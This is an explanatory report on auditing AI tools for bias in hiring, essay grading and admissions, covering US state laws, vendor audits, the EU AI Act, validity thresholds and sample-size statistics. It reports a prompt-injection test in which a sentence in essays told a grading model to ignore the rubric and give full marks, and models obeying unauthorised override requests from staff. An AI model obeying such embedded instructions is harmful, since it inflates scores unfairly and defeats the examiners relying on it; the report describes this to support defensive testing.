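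Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Someone who gets a bad outcome is entitled to an explanation of the decision and a way to ask what data the tool used. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado’s Repeal and Replacement* adds that they can also ask for "meaningful human review".

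Applicants could use these rights to correct an error in their own file, such as a missing licence. The rights are much less useful against a small penalty applied to a whole group, because each rejected applicant sees only their own result.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI has delayed enforcement. According to LawFuel, a court has suspended it until 14 days after ruling on a request from xAI to block the law, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules. The law could therefore take effect in January before the attorney general can enforce it.

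### Connecticut and the state rules compared

Connecticut's SB 5, signed in late May 2026, is milder still. It covers systems whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision (quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, 2026). Its employment rules require disclosure but not risk assessment, and they apply only to systems deployed from 1 October 2027, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law does create a state-supervised trial of outside organisations that verify AI systems, but it relies on disclosure rather than mandatory audits, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*.

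| State | Start of employment rules | Main requirement | Testing required? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | No discrimination; keep records for four years | No, but tests count as evidence | State and individuals |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | No discriminatory effect; give notice | No | State and individuals |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended | Notice, explanation and human review | No | Attorney general |
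| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | Disclosure | No | Attorney general |

An employer with applicants in all four states could comply with every notice requirement without calculating a selection rate. But it would face a legal risk in California and Illinois if the software discriminated, which is a reason to test even without a law that expressly requires it.

### The pymetrics and HireVue audits

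Two vendors paid for audits before any law required them. Pymetrics sold games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. It compared applicants' results with those of an employer's successful staff. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics checked the model's impact ratios on a separate group of people and rejected any version that failed the four-fifths rule.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Christo Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. Researchers at Northeastern University examined Pymetrics's source code and tested whether it applied this check, whether models used race or sex as an input, and whether an employee could bypass the safeguards by mistake or on purpose. Pymetrics passed the audit. The researchers had far more access than an auditor needs under Local Law 144, so they could report on how the system worked as well as its results.

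But the auditors had agreed to test Pymetrics's own claims. They didn't examine whether the games predicted success at work or how the games affected people with disabilities. A model that passes the check before release also may not produce the same ratios among an employer's real applicants. Pymetrics paid the university a little over $100,000, had a say in what the audit examined, and had some of its staff, including its chief executive, as co-authors of the paper. The paper disclosed this arrangement, which doesn't make the findings false.

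HireVue's audit drew more criticism. The company hired ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced in January 2021 that ORCAA had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit covered only one use, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. He also pointed out that it relied on documents and interviews instead of an independent analysis of the models and their data, and that HireVue restricted what readers could do with the report.

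HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Critics had attacked that feature for years, and the audit didn't assess it. Someone who read only the headline might have thought that ORCAA had cleared the most disputed part of the product.

### What the UK regulator found

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited companies that developed or supplied AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The companies took part voluntarily, and the office chose its own questions. It published its findings in November 2024 without saying which companies had which faults.

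Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, often without the applicants' knowledge. Some collected far more personal information than they needed from job sites and social networks, and kept it indefinitely. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted 97% of them.

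An impact ratio wouldn't have revealed most of these problems. A search filter that excludes women acts before there is a list of scored applicants to analyse, and New York City's rules don't cover searches among people who haven't applied. The regulator also warned that guessed characteristics weren't accurate enough to monitor bias properly, which casts doubt on some vendors' internal tests. But the regulator's report gave no selection rates, so an employer couldn't use it to compare two products.

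### Do published ratios deter bad tools?

Supporters of published ratios can point out that an audit may help before anyone reads it. A vendor that expects its customers to publish the ratios has a reason to calculate them early and fix a bad result, and an employer choosing between two products can ask for both sets of figures. Even a crude ratio can be useful for this, since it can reveal a problem without identifying the cause.

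Some employers seem to take the audit figures seriously enough to withhold them. Jacob Metcalf, one of Wright's co-authors, has said that auditors told the researchers about employers that paid for audits and then did not publish them because the numbers were bad. The employers' lawyers feared a federal discrimination case more than the city's fines, which are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for a later one. The EEOC's retreat has since reduced that fear, though private plaintiffs can still use a published ratio against an employer.

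Withholding audits also makes the published ones less representative. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and half have impact ratios below 0.8. If 20% of the employers with ratios of 0.8 or higher publish their audits, and only 4% of the others do, the public sees ten good results and two bad ones. About 83% of the published audits show acceptable ratios, although only 50% of the employers have them.

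Because the law's scope is narrow, the required audits miss age, disability and the effect of a strict cutoff, though an employer can still spot a large gap from a ratio calculated at the median. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies, and seldom face a check, so the published audits can't show how common bad tools are or whether publication deters their use. To find that out, a researcher would need audits of the same tools from before and after the law took effect, including tools that employers stopped using, but New York City keeps no register of the tools in use.

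## How are automated essay grading and admissions tools checked?

Exam bodies can check essay scorers more thoroughly than employers can check hiring software, because people can mark the same essays again. But in the United States, the best methods exist mostly as professional guidance, and universities have no equivalent routine for checking AI that reads applications. The European Union has passed a law that covers grading, admissions and hiring, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027, and vendors will then assess their own tools.

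### Is the score good enough for its use?

Testing specialists call a score valid if evidence supports the way people use it. The same score may therefore be valid for helping a teacher plan next week's lessons but not for deciding who graduates.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, is the main US statement of this approach. Under the 2014 edition, developers of automated scoring should show, before students' results depend on it, that the software agrees with human markers and doesn't introduce systematic bias against subgroups. A developer that wants to keep its algorithm secret can let independent experts review it under a confidentiality agreement. The Standards aren't law, but federal education law gives them some force by requiring state tests to be valid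 and reliable under nationally recognised testing standards.

In 2012 three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, turned these principles into a procedure for essay scoring. Wilkens and colleagues, who used it to evaluate scorers for the French TCF exam, describe five areas to examine:

1. whether the software measures the abilities that the test is meant to measure
2. how well its marks agree with human marks
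3. whether its marks relate to other evidence, such as scores on other parts of the test, as human marks do
4. whether the results hold for other tasks and other groups of test-takers
5. how using the software changes final decisions, overall and for each subgroup

Williamson and his co-authors also proposed numerical limits:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Kappa between machine and human marks | At least 0.70 |
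| Drop in kappa compared with two human markers | No more than 0.10 |
| Standardized mean difference, all students | No more than 0.15 in either direction |
| Standardized mean difference, each subgroup | No more than 0.10 in either direction |

The minimum of 0.70 was chosen because a scorer at that level accounts for about half of the variation in human marks (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The limit on the drop from human-human to human-machine agreement makes the test harder where people agree well. If two human markers have a kappa of 0.85 with each other, a machine that has a kappa of 0.74 with a human marker passes the first test but fails the second, because the drop is 0.11. All four limits are conventions, and an exam that decides who graduates may need stricter ones.

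### Passing overall and failing for one group

The separate limit for subgroups matters because a small group has little effect on the overall figures. In this invented example, the standard deviation of human marks is 1.0:

| | Essays | Average human mark | Average machine mark | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language learners | 100 | 2.80 | 2.60 | −0.20 |
| Other pupils | 900 | 3.50 | 3.53 | +0.03 |
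| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.43 | 3.44 | +0.01 |

The scorer is well within the overall limit of 0.15, but it scores English language learners too low by twice the amount the subgroup limit allows. Kappa wouldn't reveal the problem either, because these differences would only lower a kappa of 0.800 to about 0.798.

A developer also needs enough essays from each group. If machine and human marks have the same spread and a correlation of r, the margin of error for a group of n essays is roughly

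margin = 1.96 × √(2 × (1 − r)) / √n

With a correlation of 0.8 and 100 essays, the margin is 0.12, so the true difference for English language learners in the example could be anywhere from −0.08, which passes, to −0.32, which fails badly. With 600 essays, the margin falls to 0.05, and the same result would be a clear failure. If English language learners were a tenth of all pupils, a random sample would need about 6,000 essays to include 600 of theirs.

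### What test makers publish

The TCF evaluation is a good example of publishing fairness results, which it reports by gender, main language and type of task. France Éducation international, which runs the exam, took part in the research. But Wilkens and colleagues had to leave out the third area, comparison with other evidence of ability, because they had no access to candidates' other scores.

Researchers at ETS and Cambium have also published results by group, but parents can't learn from these results how their own state's essay-scoring engine treats different groups. For that, the state would have to publish the number of essays, the kappa and the standardized difference for each subgroup, preferably for each writing topic.

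### Re-marking, routing and appeals

The checks have to continue after the scorer goes into use, because topics and students change. New Hampshire's and Texas's systems send up to about a quarter of essays to human graders. Both send unusual essays, and Texas also sends some at random. Grading the unusual essays by hand can correct those students' marks, but only the random sample can give a fair estimate of how the scorer treats everyone else.

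Even a large random sample can contain few essays from a small group. Suppose a state has 100,000 essays and people re-mark a random 5% of them. A group that makes up 4% of pupils would contribute about 200 essays. If the correlation between human and machine scores is 0.8, the margin of error for that group would be 0.09, nearly as large as the subgroup limit. The state could get a better estimate by re-marking a larger share of essays from small groups, as long as the markers don't see the machine's score first.

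Appeals catch a different kind of mistake, such as a surprisingly low mark for one student. Karjus and colleagues report that only 69 students, about 1% of the total, appealed in Estonia's upper secondary exam in 2023, and 51% of them had their score raised. Appeals are unlikely to reveal a small penalty that affects everyone in a group.

### Estonia's trial

Estonia plans to move its grade 9 basic school exam onto computers in 2027 and its upper secondary exam in later years. When Karjus and colleagues tested models on trial essays, the models' results varied a good deal between the two exams. The table shows how far each model's average total, out of 27 points, was above or below the human average, and how often its totals fell within the human range. That range runs from the sum of the lower human marks on the nine criteria to the sum of the higher ones.

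| Model | Grade 9 difference | Grade 9 in range | Grade 12 difference | Grade 12 in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 46% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 61% | +1.73 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 64% | +4.68 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 67% | – | – |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 68% | – | – |

GPT-4.1's scores fell outside the range of human scores for nearly two-thirds of the grade 12 essays, although the paper's conclusion describes the models as "always staying within the human score range". Telling the model to be stricter only reduced how much it overscored essays on average from 4.68 points to 4.27. The grade 9 results are better, and all of these models are now old. But the difference between the grades shows why an exam body has to test a model on each exam separately.

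Karjus and colleagues suggest that experts first mark a set of essays and use the results to choose the best software for each criterion. They don't propose letting the software mark alone. One option is to have it replace one of the two human markers, with another person settling large disagreements.

Estonia's current limit for calling in a third marker is a 30% difference between marks, which would be about 8 points on the 27-point scale. A model that marked 4.68 points too high on average would often stay within that limit, and averaging its mark with a human one would raise the typical score by 2.3 points. The exam body would therefore need to correct this error before using the model as a second marker.

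To test whether students could cheat, the researchers also added a sentence to 100 grade 9 essays telling the model to ignore the rubric and give full marks. GPT-4.1's scores rose by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained at least 2. A human marker would probably notice such a sentence. Ordinary agreement tests wouldn't reveal the weakness because honest essays don't contain one.

The study's main results don't compare groups of students, even though the data recorded their sex. In its results, the paper uses "bias" to mean that a model is too harsh or too generous overall. Estonia would still need to check for differences between groups, such as native Estonian speakers and others, before relying on any of these models.

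### England's rule against AI as the only marker

Tes' *Exams* reports that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Part of the reason is that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who makes judgements about a student's attainment, according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications.

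Ofqual (2026) repeated that position in January in a working paper on the benefits and risks of AI marking. That month its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A-levels, the main national exams at 16 and 18 (Heart, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). Ofqual revised its general policy on AI (Ofqual, 2024) on 16 July 2026. The new summary emphasises innovation and growth more, but lists no change to the rule on sole markers.

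The rule still allows AI to be used as a second marker or as a check on human marks. It doesn't specify whether the human marker may see the machine's mark first. Ofqual's general rules also require exam boards to monitor their qualifications for features that could disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. That duty could cover marking software, but it doesn't set a numerical limit like Williamson and his co-authors' 0.10.

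### Admissions guidance without audits

US universities have much less guidance to follow. The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), which represents admissions officers and school counsellors, added two sentences on AI to its *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* in August 2025. NACAC says members should promote ethical practices in the use of AI, and it "encourages continued learning and collaboration" so that any use fits its values of transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity.

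The guide doesn't tell universities to test their tools, compare results between groups or publish anything about accuracy, but it recommends that colleges publish the factors they consider in admissions decisions, which could reasonably include an AI score. NACAC's report on transparency in admissions goes further and includes a committee's recommendation for specific guidelines on how to tell applicants about AI's role in reviewing and selecting them.

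NACAC couldn't easily enforce such guidelines. Members once had to follow its ethics code, but in 2017 the Justice Department objected that parts of the code restricted competition. Since 2020 the guide has contained only recommendations. The advocacy group Student Defense (2026) has also published a voluntary list of dos and don'ts for using AI to evaluate applications.

The United States appears to have no general legal requirement to audit admissions tools for bias. Civil rights law bars universities that take federal money from discriminating by race or, in most cases, by sex, but it doesn't prescribe a test of their software. New York City's audit law covers only hiring and promotion. Virginia Tech therefore tested its essay model by choice, and it can also choose whether to publish the results by group.

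### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, instead puts many education and recruitment tools in the same "high-risk" category. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance lists software that ranks resumes as an example, even if recruiters can override the ranking. This is broader than New York City's definition.

In education, the category includes software that evaluates university applications or proposes grades that count towards a final result. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance treats some supporting tools as exempt, such as software that translates or categorizes application documents. Software that looks for odd patterns in teachers' past grading is also exempt, as long as a person investigates what it finds.

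Systems covered by the exemption for organising files could still cause some harm. The Commission gives the example of a system that extracts information from resumes into a database for recruiters to search. If that system regularly fails to recognise foreign qualifications, people who hold them won't appear in the search results, even though the software doesn't score anyone.

### Duties for vendors and users

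The Act puts most duties on the provider, usually the vendor. It must:

- identify risks to people's rights, reduce them, and keep doing so while the product is in use
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination
- document the system and have it log its operation automatically
- design it so that a person can understand its limits and override its output

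The employer, university or exam body that uses the system must have trained people oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants or students about it. Public bodies must also assess its effect on people's rights before first using it. The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or kappa, so its effect on bias will depend partly on technical standards, which are late.

To make bias testing easier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets vendors and users process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health when no other data would do. They must keep the data secure, delete them after correcting the bias, and give no other party access to them. On its face, the last condition would stop an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to its vendor or an outside auditor under this provision. The auditor might have to send its test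 to the employer and get back only the totals.

If teachers mark with a general chatbot, their school could become responsible for proving that the chatbot grades properly, with no right to the developer's help. Under the Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. The original developer must normally help with documents and technical access, but the amended law removes that obligation if the developer clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

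### Who checks, and from when

Vendors of hiring, admissions and grading software will have to check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. They verify their own quality management and examine their own technical documents (steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). The procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*), which is an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

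Regulators can still investigate, and national bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain a vendor's documents through the authority that supervises AI products. These documents could provide evidence that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get, but only if someone requests them and the vendor ran the right tests.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law of 8 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and education, as listed in the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Existing discrimination and data protection law already applies to employers and schools in the EU.

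The new duties apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside a resume screener would probably count as a significant change. Vendors can keep selling an unchanged version to new customers, and a private employer could keep using an old, unchanged screener without any of these checks. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include many state exam bodies and public universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

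## What would adequate assurance have to include?

Assurance means all the tests, records, monitoring and outside review that justify confidence in a system, and a bias audit is only one part of it. Every test described so far misses some faults, so an adequate procedure has to combine several. It also has to define what the score should measure before anyone can judge whether a gap between groups is justified.

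| Step | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the quality to measure | A history exam scorer that mainly rewards polished English |
| 2. Show that scores track that quality | A screener that scores almost everyone near the top |
| 3. Change only the cues in identical material | A lower score for the same resume under another name |
| 4. Compare real outcomes by group at the actual cutoff | A rule against career gaps that passes every name test but rejects more women |
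| 5. Test reviewers with the tool | Recruiters who copy a biased shortlist |
| 6. Monitor, and retest after every change | An old cutoff that rejects far more people under a new model |
| 7. Keep records and offer appeals | A licence that the software dropped when it read the file |

Two protocols from 2026 cover parts of this list. Yashwant and colleagues published ManpowerGroup's suite of nine measures in August, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* set out a four-stage test of job adverts in September. Neither covers real applicants' results or tests human reviewers.

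### Define the decision and fix the limits

"Ranks candidates by fit" is too vague to test. A testable definition for the backend engineer's job might be that the software picks 20 people for a phone interview based on evidence that they have built and tested web services. The definition also makes clear which details should not affect the selection. A second language should make no difference for this job, though it is a qualification for a sales job with German customers.

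The employer should choose its pass limits at the same time. Yashwant and colleagues warn against "threshold-shopping", adjusting the limits after seeing the results until the system passes. They recommend recording the limits and settings before the test. Their scheme has a strict set of limits and a relaxed set for executives, and they say a report should always show both. That is a sensible safeguard, but a seller could still quote only the relaxed result in a brochure.

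### Show that scores track the quality

An employer can start by testing the tool on resumes whose correct ranking is known. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, took 186 real job descriptions and had two language models write resumes that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added preferred ones, and asked nine models to pick the better resume of a pair or declare a tie. Each range in the table covers the resumes from the two writing models.

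| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were ties, which a product that must rank everyone would break arbitrarily. On anonymised real resumes, the models were right about 9 percentage points less often. These models are no longer the newest, but an employer can run the same test on its current model with its own job postings. Castleman and colleagues point out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. The employer also needs evidence about different people, for example by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores.

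Exam bodies can compare the software's marks with human marks, but they have to choose the measure of agreement carefully. Gayed's scorer was within one band of ETS's rating for 99.98% of essays. But there were only three bands, so a rating could be further off only if the scorer confused the lowest band with the highest. Among essays that ETS had rated low, the scorer gave the same rating to 66% of those by East Asian writers and 48% of those by European writers. It rated nearly all the others one band higher.

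The number of human-marked essays needed to detect that a model is consistently too harsh or too generous depends on the size of the error. Kucia and colleagues needed between 5 and 1,460 essays, and in 2 of 200 combinations of model, prompt and essay set they couldn't detect an error. The largest number came from a model that was only about 0.05 points too harsh. These are minimums, since a new sample of the same size would detect the error only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many essays.

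### Change the cues on the configured product

The test should use the product with the employer's own settings and cutoff, and it should signal race and sex through more than names. When Castleman and colleagues added awards or memberships that revealed race and sex to equally qualified resumes, models wrongly preferred the white man in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% for candidates from the other groups. Applicants may also hide instructions for the software in their documents, so the employer needs to test whether the product follows them.

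ManpowerGroup's suite shows why one measure isn't enough. The table gives its strict limits and the results for nine altered versions of each resume.

| Measure | What it checks | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | Average change in score | At most 0.02 | 0.001–0.007 |
| Rank change | Average places moved, divided by 10 | At most 0.50 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Flip rate | Candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | At most 5% | 1.6–3.2% |
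| Retention | Share of the original top 10 who stay | At least 80% | 84–92% |
| Impact ratio | Retention divided by that of the unaltered resumes | At least 0.80 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Recall | Share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | At least 0.80 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Ranking quality | How near the top suitable candidates are | At least 0.80 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Equal opportunity | Change in the share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | At most 0.10 | 0–0.04 |
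| Equalized odds | The larger of that change and the change for unsuitable candidates | At most 0.10 | 0–0.04 |

Including those on the unaltered resumes, there were 90 checks, of which 86 passed and four needed investigation. One was the rank change for resumes altered to suggest an older woman with a disability. Their average score rose slightly, but candidates moved 5.3 places on average. The other three checks measured ranking quality, and one of them used the unaltered resumes, so it had nothing to do with bias.

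The suite deliberately includes unsuitable candidates. Without them, a system could pass by giving extra points to everyone in a group, qualified or not.

However, the suite's impact ratio has a serious flaw, because it can't show whether a group loses places. The suite ranks each altered version separately, with ten places for 100 candidates, so every version's true selection rate is 10%. The published ratio measures only how much the shortlist changes. A vendor that adopts the suite should rank original and altered resumes together and compare their selection rates.

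### Test each job advert

A model may treat groups alike with one advert and differently with another, so *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* recommends four stages for every advert:

1. Count the words linked to competitive, cooperative, inclusive or exclusionary language, and flag an advert dominated by one kind.
2. Give the advert to the live model with a balanced set of candidate profiles from different groups, and collect its recommendation scores. Also have it rate the job in the role of job seekers from those groups.
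3. Apply the real cutoff and calculate impact ratios. If any ratio is below 0.8, revise the advert or send it to a person.
4. Save the inputs, outputs, calculations and revisions.

The third stage needs many profiles for each group, because if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a group with one profile will have a selection rate of either 0% or 100%. The profiles should also include realistic work histories, which the original experiments lacked.

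The role-play in the second stage addresses a real problem, because an advert can put people off applying and selection rates count only those who apply. Under US guidelines, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), smaller gaps may count if the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately". But a model playing a job seeker is weak evidence of what real people would do. The employer would learn more by comparing who applies after seeing each of two versions of the advert.

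### How many applicants a test needs

Real outcomes are the only direct evidence of how the tool affects applicants, but they require large numbers. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that, for two equal groups with selection rates a and b, becomes

applicants per group = 7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists. For rates of 10% and 8%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200. Every row below has an impact ratio of exactly 0.8.

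| Selection rates | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 30% and 24% | 860 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 17,300 |

A small employer with 250 male and 250 female applicants would detect a gap between selection rates of 10% and 8% only about 12% of the time, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the software is unbiased.

The paired test in step 3 needs far fewer, because each pair holds everything but the cue constant:

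pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs that split / gap²

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for the two resumes in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, detecting a 2-percentage-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 pairs, which requires 2,280 answers. Even a small employer could afford that or ask its vendor to do it. A half-point gap would take about 18,200 pairs, and several pairs built from the same resume provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

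Real outcomes are even harder to test for intersecting groups. If Black women are 5% of applicants, an employer needs about 31,000 applicants, including 1,540 Black women, to compare their 8% selection rate with everyone else's 10%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence. If a screen rejects 90% of all applicants, a group with fewer than 35 members cannot show a significant disadvantage even if all of them are rejected. Paired tests avoid this limit because a tester can make as many versions of an application for Black women as for anyone else.

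Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 90 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one is almost certain. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* used a threshold of 0.0028 (0.05 divided by 18). One version of Claude scored a finance resume significantly higher with names from five of the six groups than with no name, but only one of those five results met the stricter threshold. The stricter threshold also raises the sample size needed to tell a 10% rate from an 8% rate to about 6,000 per group.

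Yashwant and colleagues used a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Three of their nine impact ratios were significant before the correction, and none were afterwards. The lack of significant results is weak evidence of safety, because each ratio came from only 50 shortlist places. An auditor would do better to name a few main comparisons in advance and follow up any other warning with a paired test.

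### Test reviewers and keep monitoring

Since people in experiments largely followed biased recommendations, an employer that relies on reviewers should test its own reviewers. Recruiters could choose among invented applicants after seeing no recommendation, the tool's real recommendation, or one that deliberately favours a group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in how often they favour that group takes about 55 independent decisions in each condition, and detecting a rise to 60% takes about 385. Decisions by the same recruiter aren't independent of one another, so 50 of them don't count as 50 towards these totals.

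Before switching to a new model, prompt or cutoff, the employer should run the old and new versions on the same applications and check who would gain or lose an interview. The test set should include new resumes each time, in case developers have trained the model on the old ones.

Adequate assurance has to include checking real outcomes on a fixed schedule. If an employer tests a fair tool every month at the 5% significance level, and the tests are statistically independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The employer could use a stricter threshold for the monthly checks, but should still investigate a sudden change straight away.

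### Records and appeals

For each decision, the employer should keep the original document, the text the software extracted, the score, the versions of the model and prompt, the cutoff and any change a person made. Without the extracted text, nobody can tell whether the software misjudged a qualification or never received it.

Roy and colleagues add that the record should separate evidence from exceptions. If a manager waives a required licence, the record shouldn't say that the applicant has one. Their models followed about 65% of override requests from staff without permission. This fell to about 1% when the prompt gave clear permission rules and marked off user requests and resume text. Ordinary software could enforce such permissions more reliably than a prompt.

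An appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the score, and it has to happen while the decision can still be changed. An exam body can correct a mark months later, but an employer may have filled the job within days. Before scoring, employers could let applicants check the facts extracted from their resumes, which would prevent some errors without a full appeal.

### Who should hold the demographic data?

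Employers and schools can ask people directly for the sensitive data needed to test for bias. But applicants may fear that recruiters will see their answers, and one employer often has too few applicants for a useful test. Vendors could combine data from many customers and detect whether one tool rejects the same people everywhere. That would give one company sensitive data about millions of applicants, and European law may prevent customers from sharing it for bias testing.

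As a reasonable compromise, the employer could store the answers where recruiters can't see them, run the auditor's calculations on its own computers, and release only the totals. An independent body could then combine the totals, but it would have to compare groups within each employer first. Suppose one employer passes 50% of its 100 female and 300 male applicants, and another passes 10% of its 300 female and 100 male applicants. Each passes women and men at the same rate, but the combined totals show a pass rate of 20% for women and 40% for men.

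Some people will decline to state their demographic group. The results should show how many did, as under New York City's rules, and nobody should guess their group from their names.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

If the vendor pays for the audit, the cost falls on the company that profits from the tool, and the auditor may get better access. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope or soften bad findings. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor and charging the vendor a fee. This depends on the regulator having enough money and expertise, and New York City's record on hiring audits isn't encouraging.

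Who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. A vendor could pay a fixed fee to a separate body, which would appoint the auditor and approve the scope of the audit. If no regulator will set up such a body, large customers could. At a minimum, the auditor should be free to add tests and publish bad results, and should disclose any other work for the vendor. An outsider doesn't need to run every routine paired test, as long as the auditor can repeat a sample of them.

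### How should the duties divide?

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model maker | Keep versions stable, announce changes, give auditors access |
| Vendor | Test the configured product, log its results, combine evidence across customers |
| Employer, school or university | Define the quality, set the cutoff, measure real outcomes, test reviewers |

The argument for putting most duties on the organization using the tool is that it knows the job or exam and makes the final decision. But a small firm can't examine a language model, and thousands of customers would repeat the same tests. Vendors are better placed to run these tests once for everyone, but they can't establish that a score predicts good work at a particular employer. Model makers are even further from the decision and often don't know how a customer uses their model.

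When duties are shared, each party can point to another as responsible, as happened over the applicant data in *Mobley*. Contracts should specify who supplies each piece of evidence and by when. If nobody can supply it, the user shouldn't let the tool reject people. A teacher who marks with a general chatbot has no vendor to provide this evidence, so the school should limit the chatbot to comments and practice work unless the school can run the tests itself.

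### What should they publish?

Publication lets applicants and buyers compare tools, and lets researchers find patterns that a single employer can't see. The main argument against it is that fear of lawsuits may lead companies to test less. Vendors could also tune their products to a published set of test resumes.

Publishing the results and methods while keeping the test items private would deal with the second problem. Yashwant and colleagues haven't released their code, resumes or full audit report, but they offer access on request if the company approves. An outside auditor's right to inspect shouldn't depend on that approval.

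The first problem is harder to solve. A law could require companies to publish their figures, so that they couldn't avoid bad ones by not testing. Or it could give some legal protection to companies that test and promptly fix the problems they find, but this shouldn't prevent rejected applicants from using the figures.

A useful summary would include the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group at the cutoff actually used, the uncertainty in those rates, the version tested, any failed checks, and what the company did about them. The company may need to combine several years of data for very small groups to protect people's privacy.

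### Where grading and admissions differ

Exam bodies usually release all results at once, so they can check each group's marks before anyone receives them and have people re-mark the affected essays if they find a problem. Employers make hiring decisions continuously, so they may find a problem only after rejecting hundreds of people.

Universities can also check a whole year's decisions before sending them. But a doctoral programme may have only a few hundred applicants a year, and combining several years works only if the tool and the applicants stay similar. Universities also disagree about which qualities to measure, such as past achievement, likely success or contribution to the class. A university that can't say which quality it wants to measure should use software to organise applications and leave the scoring to people.

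### What result should stop use?

A fixed limit such as an impact ratio of 0.8 is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't account for statistical uncertainty. With 3,200 applicants per group and observed rates of 10% and 8%, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.68 to 0.94. This shows a difference between the groups, but the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. With 250 applicants per group, the range is 0.46 to 1.40, so there may be no difference at all.

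The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside audit should start by assuming the system is fair and look for evidence against it, while a company's own audit might start from the opposite assumption. When the sample is small, the first approach makes it easier for an unfair tool to pass, and the second can block a fair one. Even if both groups truly had a 10% selection rate, showing that the gap was below 2 percentage points would take about 3,500 applicants per group. Since companies control most of the evidence, it seems fair to make them show that a tool is safe, but small employers should be able to rely on combined results from similar users.

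Different failures call for different responses:

- Stop at once if the software applies a rule based on a protected characteristic, or if changing a cue moves pass rates by more than the agreed limit.
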